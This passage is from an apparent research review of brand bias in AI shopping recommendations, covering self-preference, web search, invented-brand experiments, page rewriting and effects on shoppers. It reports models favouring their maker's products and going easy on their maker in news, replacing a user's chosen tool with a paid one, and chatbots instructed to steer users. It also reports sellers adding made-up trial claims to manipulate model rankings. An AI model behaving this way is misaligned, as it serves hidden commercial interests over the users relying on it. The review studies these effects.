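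Post-training may also contribute to the preference for American brands. Rienecker and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to English-language, American-centred training text, which is plausible, but they did not examine any of that text. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces models' preferences for particular countries to post-training and reports that the prompt's language can strengthen or weaken them. Only one of its 14 models, from the French company Mistral, favoured France after post-training, and only when prompted in French. That result comes from a single model, and the study tested preferences for countries, not brands. Neither study shows how much of the preference for American brands comes from training text and how much from post-training.

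### Products of the model's own maker

Some companies that develop models also sell products the models can recommend. Code is a good place to look for favouritism, because a program that needs speech recognition or online storage has to use some provider's service, and the code shows which one.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write programs for 30 purposes. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if programs use all providers equally and approaches 1 if they use only one of many. For example, if one of five providers appeared in 96 of 100 programs and the other four appeared in one each, the index would be 0.76. The median across the models was 0.80.

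Ownership can't explain most of this concentration. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, although Google doesn't own DeepSeek. Across 15 purposes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve, most models preferred Amazon. Gemini preferred Google for eight of them, which could indicate favouritism, but Meta's Llama also used Google more than Amazon.

Market share does not explain it either. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in over 30% of the programs for cloud hosting, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the selection of data and the training method must also matter. Alternatively, market share may be a poor measure of how often a brand appears in training data, since a large company can spend a lot on Azure without publishing any code that uses it.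 The prompts also asked for open-source services, which is odd because the candidates are commercial clouds.

The models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition tool, it rewrote the code to use a paid Google service. Across all tasks that started from existing code, the models made such replacements in about 2% of responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%.

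A later test separates favouritism from popularity more convincingly. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose makers have ties to a service provider with three unaffiliated models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It measures bias as the share of programs in which a model uses its own maker's services, minus the average share in which the unaffiliated models use them. If Gemini used Google in 60% of programs and the unaffiliated models did so in 45%, the bias would be 15 percentage points. The subtraction should remove the effect of popularity, because all the models should tend to use a service that is simply well known.

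Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own provider, by up to 18.8 points. When the models worked as agents and wrote ten-file projects, the largest gap reached 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. In the most extreme case, when a model used its own provider in the first file, 90.3% of the provider choices in later, unrelated files went to that provider too. The comparison can't show whether any company intended this. The preference could also arise because a developer has more of its own manuals and sample code to train on, for example.

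Models also favour their own company's products when users ask which AI product to use. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company's products an average of 0.2 positions higher than test results would justify, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. The gap can be much larger when users ask for a single name. When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But he found no such favouritism for other products, and Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than competitors' models did.

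A model's idea of its own identity may cause part of this. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated their own maker with good words more than its competitors, but the preference reversed when the prompt identified them as a competitor's model. When the prompt identified them as Kingo, a fictional model trained by the fictional company Ramp AI, they strongly preferred Ramp AI. Training data can't explain that preference, because it contained no text about Ramp AI. The test measured word associations, so it doesn't show how much identity changes recommendations.

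In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) found a related pattern when they asked 21 models about 206 unfavourable news stories involving seven AI companies. Responses from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI models were milder about the model's own maker than about the other companies, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google models showed no clear tendency. The study covered news rather than shopping, but the result makes it less likely that self-promotion is specific to product rankings.

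All of this concerns a narrow group of products, mostly software and AI services. It can't explain why six models from three companies all name DeWalt for drills, since none of those companies makes drills.

### Whether the recommended brands are simply better

As Monaco and colleagues acknowledge, models may also recommend some brands because those brands are good. Brooks shoes and Makita drills may deserve the praise reviewers give them, and a model that has learned from those reviews passes on useful information. This would explain why models recommend Firefox but name Chrome. In that case, a gap between recommendations and market share suggests that the model has learned more than which brands sell well.

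The audits of shopping recommendations can't show whether quality explains which brands models name, because they compared brands by salience, searches, revenue or country and did not test the products. Malthouse's team, for example, did not check whether a Craftsman drill would have suited the shoppers in its requests as well as the DeWalt that the models probably recommended to most of them. Where researchers have an outside measure of quality, it doesn't fully explain the recommendations. Dubash and Friedler found self-promotion even after allowing for test results, and *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models favoured companies with a lot of media exposure over those with sound finances.

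A brand's reputation can also outlast the quality of its products. If a coffee machine maker switches to cheaper parts, thousands of old reviews remain in the training data, and a model without web search cannot detect that they are out of date.

*Incumbent Advantage* offered models one real skincare brand and nine invented ones, all with the same price, rating and ingredients. The models never recommended an invented brand, and quality can't explain why, because the products were identical.

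## Whether product facts and web search weaken the pull of a known brand

Products usually differ in price, ratings and reviews, and a chatbot with web search can look these up. In experiments, clear differences between products quickly weaken the advantage of a familiar brand in most models, but web search leaves the advantage of popular brands about as large as before.

### How a search-based answer is made

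When a language model uses web search, it writes queries, a search tool fetches pages, and the model composes an answer from them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 13 times each. They recorded its queries, the pages it found and the pages it cited.

The model turned each question into about four short queries, often with words the user had not written. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. The wording also changed almost every time, so two sets of queries for the same question on the same day had a Jaccard overlap of only 2.7%.

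The search tool returned a ranked list of about 26 pages per question, and the model cited three of them in its answer. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th, and it never cited a page from outside the list. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists other reasons a page can go uncited: faulty page code, text that the system cuts off too early, and a poor match with what the user wanted.

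A model's memory of brands can affect every step of a web search. Chen and Koudas also asked the model, without search, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When it did search, its queries included the brands it had named from memory in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. Websites it had named ranked higher in its search results, and at equal rank they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. In the final answers, no cited page supported 46% of the mentions of brands that the user had not named, though some of these names may have come from pages that the model read but did not cite. The links between memory and citations are also correlations, and well-known brands differ from others in size and press coverage.

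### Popular brands with and without search

Monaco and colleagues compared answers with and without web search. They wrote 80 questions in Italian, based on real Google searches, about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. Each question had four versions, one without a persona and one with each of three personas. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar answered every version ten times with search and ten times without, giving 19,200 answers in total. The analysis covers the 1,176 brands that at least one model mentioned five times or more.

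The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched Google for its name. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it. The difference between 0.87 and 0.89 could easily be chance. Both numbers are small because most of the 1,176 brands are irrelevant to any given question. With web search, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine.

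The similar averages hide changes in opposite directions. The slope, or the number of extra answers per 100 for a tenfold increase in popularity, changed significantly in four of the 12 combinations of engine and sector:

| Engine and sector | Slope without search | Slope with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, insurance | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Perplexity, insurance | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| GPT, travel | 0.70 | 0.54 |
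| Perplexity, sport | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Without search, Perplexity named hardly any insurers, so it had almost no brand preference that search could weaken. The comparison may also understate the effect of search, because the engines were free not to use it. GPT searched in 98% of the calls that allowed it and Perplexity in all of them, but Gemini in only 44%. Gemini's slope was 0.95 when it searched and 1.34 when it could not. However, Gemini chose when to search, so the difference may come from the kind of question it searched on.

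The slopes could be equal even if the engines used what they found, because web pages may favour popular brands about as much as the training text does. Monaco and colleagues found that answers with more similar queries also named more similar brands. They had expected the queries to make little difference because the brands would come mostly from memory. When GPT searched, 95.5% of its brand mentions had a match in at least one of the sources it returned.

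Memory may still steer the search towards those sources, since GPT's first queries can name brands that the user did not. Of the travel brands GPT mentioned, its first search included 45% of those in the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%. The difference was not significant in the other two sectors, so brand names in the first search cannot explain the popularity bias in every sector.

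Describing the shopper weakened the bias more than search did. The slope was 0.98 without a persona, 0.80 with a persona who wanted to spend as little as possible, and 0.85 when that persona was more relaxed about money. A third persona, as thrifty as the first but with a different life stage or level of experience, lowered it to 0.89, which was not a significant reduction. One likely reason for the weaker bias is that the persona changed what the engines searched for. Outside insurance, 86% to 96% of calls with a thrifty persona included a price-related word in at least one query, compared with 25% to 46% of calls without a persona.

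### The same page under different names

To separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its products' quality, Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment without web search. For each of 24 questions, they gave a model the text of five product pages and asked it to rank them. They edited only one page, which had ranked near the middle in a trial run, changing nothing but the brand and product names and details such as the web address. They tested the three models from the audit and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected 38,400 rankings in the main experiment. The table shows the edited page's average rank, where 1 is the best.

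| Names on the page | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Its true brand and product | 3.21 |
| Its true brand, an invented product | 3.35 |
| A more popular real brand, an invented product | 3.41 |
| A less popular real brand, an invented product | 3.46 |
| An invented brand and product | 3.65 |

The true names raised the page by an average of 0.44 positions, equivalent to moving up one place in 44 of 100 rankings. The brand name accounted for 0.30 positions of this gain and the product name for 0.14. All four models showed a gain, from 0.24 positions for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT.

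Among real brands that did not make the product, popularity made little difference. The more popular brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches as the less popular one, but it raised the page's rank by only 0.05 positions, which was not significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22). The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of popularity. Even with the less popular brand, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher than with an invented one.

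Invented names also don't fully represent new companies, which would have websites and perhaps some reviews that a search tool could find. Monaco and colleagues suggest repeating the test with search on, using real brands founded after the models were trained.

### How large an advantage an unknown brand needs

The five pages in that experiment described different products, which limited how much a brand name could help or hurt any one of them. Chu and Hou made the product facts identical in the skincare test in *Incumbent Advantage*, and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the one real brand over nine invented ones in all 670 trials. The models also always chose Anker among USB cables and Duracell among batteries, so the result is not limited to skincare.

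The researchers then offered the models one real and one invented brand and varied a single fact. With equal ratings, the invented brand won 6.0% of the time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, it won 64.3%. A straight line between these points reaches 50% at:

0.1 × (50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) = 0.075 stars

By similar estimates, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews would also have been enough. Nobody tested an advantage of exactly 0.075 stars, and that average fits none of the models well. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger advantages raised Claude's figure to about 42.5% at most, so no rating in the test gave the invented brand an even chance with Claude. Several facts together had a much stronger effect. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the real brand won only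 about 3% of the time across all three models.

Brand names explained only 1.2% of the variation when the models ranked ten products of varying quality. The average ranks show how much this share depends on the mix of products:

| Facts about the product | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Poor | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A middling product ranked about four places higher under a real brand name, but most of the variation in the table comes from the difference between good and poor products. With the six averages weighted equally, brand accounts for 3.7% of the variation among them. Leaving out the poor products raises that share to 28%, even though the models' behaviour is the same. (The published 1.2% comes from individual rankings, so it is not directly comparable.) The 1.2% therefore understates how exposed a shopper is to brand bias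 after ruling out the bad products.

Chu and Hou conclude that models use the brand as a tiebreaker when they have no better reason to choose. They doubt that the models distrust unknown names, because overcoming distrust should take more than a rating that is a fraction of a star higher. But a slight distrust of unknown names would lead to the same choices as a slight preference for known ones, so the experiment can't really show which one explains the results.

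### When an agent does the shopping

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which an agent sees eight products and buys one. They told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose something that would suit a typical person. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two bought it about 25% of the time. Staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow never sold. These figures do not isolate the effect of the brand, because the products also differed in price, ratings and description.

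The researchers did isolate the effects of ratings, labels and position, which they varied at random. They used a conditional logit model, which gives each product a utility, U, and calculates its chance of selection from the utilities of all eight:

P(product j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

An extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating multiplies the odds that Claude will buy it by 1.63, which raises a 10% chance to 15.4%. The same increase in rating raises a 10% chance to 16.0% with Gemini and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop had a larger effect on Claude and Gemini, raising a 10% chance to 24.3% and 42.6% respectively. Claude was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that shopping agents strongly prefer the first product listed.

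Agents can overlook small advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 15.1%. A better rating cannot outweigh a brand name if the agent doesn't act on it. Agents respond more to larger differences. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), they chose mainly by customer rating, or by price when ratings were equal.

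Hotels provide a better test of brand. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and gave them each hotel's price, stars, review score and other details. Five models nearly always chose the first hotel. Of the other 23, 11 preferred all five hotel chains in the study to comparable independent hotels. Part of this was a preference for certain neighbourhoods, but seven models still preferred all five chains after an adjustment for neighbourhood. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was the strongest. Its odds of choosing a Wyndham hotel were 8.8 times those of choosing an independent one before the adjustment and 3.4 times afterwards. Listing the facts thus reduces the influence of the name without always removing it. Models from the same company were no more alike in their favourite chains than models from different companies.

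A model can also rely on a name when a fact is missing. In an example from *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), an agent looked for Star Wars children's clothes under $50. Neither of the two listings showed a price. The agent chose the one from Walmart and gave "typical Walmart pricing" as its reason.

Brand prestige can sway a model's choice even when one product is slightly better than the others. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models on sets of products in which one met all of the shopper's requirements and the others each missed one. When the researchers falsely attributed a worse product to a prestigious brand, the share of correct choices fell by 5.5 to 10 percentage points. False claims about high sales had a larger effect, lowering it by 18.5 to 24.5 points.

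They tested a wider quality gap only in hiring, and only with GPT-4o. False prestige, such as a degree from MIT, led to a 7-point drop when the weaker candidates missed one of three criteria, but no drop when they missed two. This fits the skincare results for middling products, where the name mattered only when the facts left some doubt.

### Rewriting pages to win recommendations

A small seller can change its product pages faster than it can become well known. Advising sellers on these changes is now an industry, known as generative engine optimization.

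Better style alone seems to have very little effect. In the experiment by Monaco and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rewrote the changed page in three ways: with a clearer structure, in smoother prose and in a more authoritative tone. It had to keep every fact and add none. On average, the rewrites gained 0.02 positions, compared with 0.44 for the true names, and the 95% interval rules out a gain above 0.05.

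But that experiment placed the page directly in front of the model, so it could not measure whether rewriting helps a search tool find it. Chen and Koudas studied this with 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They compared pages from the same website, because a page on a popular site gets more citations whatever its text. Each standard deviation of improvement in how closely a paragraph on the page matched people's questions went with 15.5% more citations. When they compared pages across websites, those with a section of frequently asked questions, which consultants often recommend, had 18.1% more citations. That advantage disappeared within the same website, because heavily cited websites use such sections more often.

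Choosing which product features to stress may help too. Allouah and colleagues gave another model the competitors' sales shares and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. These averages come from a few large gains, such as 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. The change was not significant in three quarters of the tests.

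Adding new claims to a product description influences models far more than rewording it. When Chu and Hou added a made-up clinical trial to an invented brand's description, the invented brand beat the real one 73.3% of the time, compared with about 4% without the claim. A rating advantage of 0.17 stars had the same effect. With the trial claim, the invented brand won 99% of the time with Gemini, 69% with GPT and 55% with Claude. A more boastful version, which added a university partnership and an award, raised GPT's figure to 92.5% but lowered Claude's to 8.8%. Claims about limited stock had little effect, and the invented brand won an average of 11.6% of the time with them.

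The advantage shrank as more sellers made the same claim. In these tests, one real brand again competed with nine invented ones, and the real brand's description stayed neutral. The table shows how often the models recommended the real brand.

| Invented brands that cite a trial | Claude | GPT | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
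| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

A single seller who cited a trial won about 80% of the recommendations. When all nine did so, they shared about 6%, or 0.7% each. But a seller who dropped the claim stood to lose even that. In 1,414 tests where only some of the invented brands made the claim, the models never recommended an invented brand that didn't. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by making the claim, whatever the others do, but they all gain almost nothing when everyone makes it.

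Chu and Hou argue that the real brand recovered because a claim everyone makes no longer distinguishes anyone, so the models return to the familiar name. This explanation is incomplete, because the real brand was then the only one without a trial. The models may have discounted the nine products with identical wording, or the one different description may have stood out. A test in which every seller worded its claim differently could help separate these explanations.

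### Known brands, famous brands and brands people search for

Popularity helps a brand when the model or its search tool has to come up with candidates, as in the audit by Monaco and colleagues. When the model is given the candidates, as in the page experiment, it only has to recognise a brand's name, and further fame adds little or nothing. Good ratings or a low price can then outweigh the name, but only for brands that are already candidates.

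Recognition can also hurt a brand. Chen and Koudas gave models descriptions of five products and either showed or hid the brand names. When the names were visible, GPT-5.4 nano placed the product from Spectrum, a US cable company, in its top three 33 percentage points less often, and Google Fiber's 12 points more often. In another version, the prompt told the model that the names were random and carried no information, yet the same description reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. A name therefore does more than break ties, because it brings in whatever the model has learned about the company, good or bad.

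The Italian slopes do not conflict with the weak link to brand salience that Malthouse and colleagues found. The slopes use Google searches as the measure of popularity, and more searches were associated with more recommendations in both studies.

Search can also work against a well-known brand. In a small test, Chu and Hou added a retrieval step that gave the models only the five of ten products whose descriptions best matched the request. When no seller cited a trial, the real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. Commercial search tools use many more signals, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

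Search may be the main way for a brand to appear in a model's answers when the model has learned little about it. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with specialised software that small companies sell to architecture and construction firms. Without web search, the model behind ChatGPT named the companies they tracked for only 2% to 16% of the questions. When ChatGPT cited an independent page that mentioned one of these companies, the odds that its answer named the company were almost 40 times as high. In the home internet market, where the model had already learned about the large providers, the odds were only about four times as high.

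## Effects on users, sellers and later training data

Experiments show that a biased assistant can change what people write about men and women, and browsing records show that some people look up the products a chatbot names. There is much less evidence about what they then buy or which sellers lose out. Most claims about the effects on later training data are predictions from theory.

### Beliefs about gender

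Research on this question began with image search. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 US adults pictures of people in four jobs little known in the US, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For some jobs, nine in ten pictures showed men, about the share that Google returned for "person" in Hungary and Turkey. For other jobs, half the pictures showed men, about the share in Iceland and Finland. Participants were more likely to think of a man in the job after seeing the mostly male pictures than after seeing the balanced ones.

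Images may affect people's gender associations more than text does. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had participants look up occupations online, some through images and some through text. On a scale where negative numbers mean female, the text group rated the occupation "model" at −0.32 and the image group rated it at −0.62. Across all 54 occupations, however, the image group's associations were only 0.06 points stronger, and the text group did not differ from a control group. Chatbots answer mostly in text, so the image results may not apply to them.

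*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with a chatbot. The researchers asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student, whose profile had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used one instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. The researchers counted a job as gender-typical if more than 60% of US workers in it had the same gender as the fictional student. They also measured agentic language as the share of sentences about independent or goal-directed behaviour.

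| Help with the essay | Essays that suggest a gender-typical job | Agentic language, men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 0.117 |
| Neutral chatbot | 39.0% | 0.032 |
| Biased chatbot | 71.4% | 0.242 |

Of the essays the biased chatbot wrote by itself, 74.0% suggested a gender-typical job, so the students passed on almost all of its bias about jobs. They passed on less of its bias in language, where the chatbot's own gap was 0.343. Most of the language gap arose because essays about women became less agentic, while essays about men hardly changed.

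The experiment used a much stronger bias than an ordinary chatbot is likely to have, and it required students to send at least three messages. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier German-language experiment by Wambsganss and others that found no transfer of bias, probably because its assistant had no measurable bias. The neutral chatbot is also less balanced than it appears in the table. Writing alone, it avoided stereotypes about women largely by suggesting male-dominated jobs, which it did for 67.5% of women and the same share of men. Its overall rate of gender-typical suggestions was 35.1%, so it suggested female-dominated jobs for only about 3% of women.

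The essays show what students were willing to write, which may differ from what they believe. Hossain and colleagues cite evidence from Williams-Ceci and others that biased writing suggestions can also shift people's attitudes, usually without their noticing. However, that work was not about gender stereotypes.

Learning that some statements came from AI did not significantly change how people rated the biased ones in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 122 Spanish speakers rated their agreement with statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Biased statements from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings", had a median rating of 3, while facts written by people, such as that women hold fewer positions of power, had a median of 4. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise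 AI content less than human content, but the lack of a significant change in ratings doesn't support that. Participants did not know which statements came from AI, so a label on each one might have had more effect.

All of these experiments concern gender. The closest evidence on race is about decisions rather than beliefs. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wilson and others as evidence that AI can alter people's hiring decisions.

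### Whether shoppers follow the advice

Shoppers say they want help from AI but prefer to decide for themselves. In a January 2026 survey of 322 US consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 31% were willing to let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it decide what to buy in any category. Yet many report that its advice has changed what they bought. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a company survey in which half of the US consumers who shop with AI said it had at least sometimes made them switch from a brand they normally buy. About as many said they had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns. These figures are only a rough guide, because people do not always remember accurately what changed their minds.

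In November 2026, the news report *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reported that new research had found that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest. Even if the figure is right, it would be weak evidence of scepticism, because a shopper who sees five drills and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions and still bought what the chatbot recommended.

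*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) uses browsing records, which avoid the problems of surveys. It links people's chatbot conversations to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how AI answers affect consumers, and they do not disclose how many people they studied, so their results need independent confirmation. The main analysis covers answers in which the chatbot was the first to name a shop that the person had not visited in the past week.

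When such an answer named a specific product, 2.07% of people visited its page at that shop within a day, about a hundred times the 0.02% rate in the same people's earlier weeks. A second comparison makes it unlikely that people were just looking at popular products. On days when people opened any product page at the shop, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while only 1.5% saw one from a similar answer the chatbot had given someone else.

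Visits to products that the answer had not named also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to at least 2.6. A biased recommendation therefore influences where shoppers start, but many see other products before they decide.

The visit rate rose by 2.2 percentage points after ChatGPT answers and 1.0 after Gemini answers. ChatGPT may be more persuasive, but the two chatbots also have different users, which could explain the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expresses a personal preference, such as "If I had to buy just one", in 79% of answers that recommend products, compared with 7% for Gemini. In an earlier study of brands, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), ChatGPT's recommendations also seemed to have a much larger effect, but the difference was no longer significant among people who used both chatbots.

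### Visits and sales

That earlier study is the best available evidence on how recommendations affect traffic to brands. It measured what people did in the week after ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini recommended a brand they had shown no recent interest in, and compared this with what the same people did in earlier weeks.

| Action within a week | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
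| Google search for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visit to the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visit to a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

A person who asks about running watches might look at several makers anyway, so Iannelli and Ai also tracked brands in the same category that the answer had left out. The rates for these brands rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. The study was not a randomised experiment, so they can't rule out that people already had the recommended brand in mind.

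In the study, the first, second and later brands in an answer gained about equally from a mention, so the share of answers that include a brand is probably a better guide to its traffic than its average rank. Famous brands also gained about as much per mention as less famous ones. If this holds, a skew in recommendations produces a proportional skew in traffic. For example, if a chatbot recommends brand A in 900 answers and brand B in 100, at 2.4 extra website visitors per 100 recommendations, A gains about 22 visitors and B about 2. But the researchers chose brands that most people recognise, so the result may not apply to small, unknown businesses.

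Sellers can't easily see these effects in their own records. In *Straight to the Product*, 89% of shop visits after a recommendation showed no sign of a link from the chatbot, and more than half followed a web search. Iannelli and Ai found that when a search came just before the first visit, the search included the recommended product's name 28% of the time. The shop's software would record that visitor as coming from Google. Counting only visitors who click a chatbot's links therefore misses most of its influence, and a brand that loses visitors because chatbots leave it out has no record of the loss.

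In a laboratory experiment described in the online magazine ProMarket, Zac and Gal gave each of 265 participants 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary online search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. The chatbot users spent more than the search group, although they trusted the advice less and found the task harder. The products they bought did not have better customer ratings.

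Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to brands. They argue that Amazon's search favours best-sellers, while chatbots direct attention to established brands, which often charge more. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of brands, because the chatbots also described the products differently. The largest increase, which averaged more than one euro, came from the chatbot instructed to steer people, so it is a poor guide to how much ordinary chatbots raise spending. Customer ratings are also a crude measure of whether a T-shirt is worth the extra money.

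Dasilva (2026), in *Lightspeed Commerce CEO*, reports that his retail technology company and the firm Vaer AI studied 460,000 AI shopping answers. Large and small retailers each made up about 38% of the sources that the chatbots cited, but large chains received 52% of the top recommendations and small retailers 20%. For searches about a specific branded product, the small retailers' share fell to 10%. Large chains may simply be more likely to stock such a product, or sell it more cheaply. Both companies have an interest in the subject. Neither their study nor the browsing studies used sellers' order data, so we don't know whether chatbots have moved sales from small brands to large ones.

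### When purchases become training data

If people follow recommendations, their purchases can shape the next recommender. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyse this mathematically, modelling the kind of system that a shop or streaming service trains on logs of customers' clicks and purchases. The system has the same basic architecture as a large language model but learns from those logs instead of web text.

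Such a system predicts a customer's next purchase from earlier ones. A mechanism called attention gives each past event a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For two products, A and B, the ratio of their total weights is:

weight of A / weight of B = (occurrences of A / occurrences of B) × e^(score of A − score of B)

The score measures how relevant the system considers a product to the current prediction. Suppose product A occurs six times and product B four times. If their scores are equal, A gets 60% of the weight. Han and colleagues show that frequent products receive larger adjustments early in training, which can raise their scores. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, the ratio of their weights grows from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.5 = 2.47, and A gets 71% of the weight despite making up only 60% of the occurrences. The proof assumes that later training does not cancel the early advantage,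 so it shows how popularity can grow but not how often this happens in real systems.

This illustration, which is not from the paper, shows what could happen if the amplification recurs. Three brands start with 50%, 30% and 20% of purchases. In each round, the recommender learns from the previous round's purchases and exaggerates the brands' shares by squaring them and rescaling the results to 100%. In one version, half of the shoppers follow the recommendations and the rest buy according to the original shares. In the other, all shoppers follow the recommendations.

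| Round | A, B and C if half follow | A, B and C if all follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 1 | 57.9%, 26.8%, 15.3% | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% |
| 2 | 63.9%, 23.4%, 12.7% | 86.6%, 11.2%, 2.2% |
| 3 | 67.6%, 20.7%, 11.7% | 98.3%, 1.7%, 0.1% |

The smallest brand, C, loses the largest proportion of its sales in both versions. When everyone follows the recommender, C almost disappears after three rounds. When half of the shoppers choose for themselves, C's share can never fall below 10%, because their purchases keep it in the data. The speed of the decline depends entirely on the squaring, which is an arbitrary choice.

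Han and colleagues' theorem about retraining leaves out the amplification and predicts a much smaller effect. In their model, each new version learns from a mixture of people's independent choices and choices shaped by the previous version. They measure concentration as the probability that two random purchases are of the same product, and they prove that this probability rises over the rounds. Each product's average share stays the same, so the increase comes only from chance. In a sample of 100 purchases, a product with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, while a product with a share of 10% has a chance of about 3 in 100,000. Rare products might therefore vanish first, as the paper's abstract warns, although the theorem does not prove it.

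With realistic amounts of data, the effect is tiny. For the three brands above, with 1,000 independent and 1,000 AI-shaped purchases per round, the paper's formula raises the concentration from 0.380 to 0.381, where it levels off. The proof also reuses the same independent choices in every round, although the text describes them as fresh. With fresh choices, the same calculation shows concentration falling slightly after the first round. The theorem is therefore weak support for the fear that retraining alone will greatly reduce the variety of products sold. Amplification is the more serious risk, but establishing it would require evidence from real shops.

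The loop would be longer for chatbots. A shopper might buy a recommended drill and review it, or a website might publish a buying guide that a chatbot wrote, and the next training corpus might then include that text. Rienecker and colleagues expect such feedback, and OpenAI's training data already includes text by its earlier models, but nobody seems to have measured how much this changes later recommendations. Brand preferences might also pass more directly between models. Parikh found uncertain evidence that a model's brand choices shift towards those of the model that rated its training answers.

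### Which harms the law covers

The law is clearest about jobs, credit and housing. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act ban discrimination based on race or sex in these areas. They apply more clearly to an employer that rejects applicants with the help of a model than to a chatbot that advises a woman to request a lower salary. EU directives also ban discrimination in employment. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems that screen applicants or assess people's credit, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

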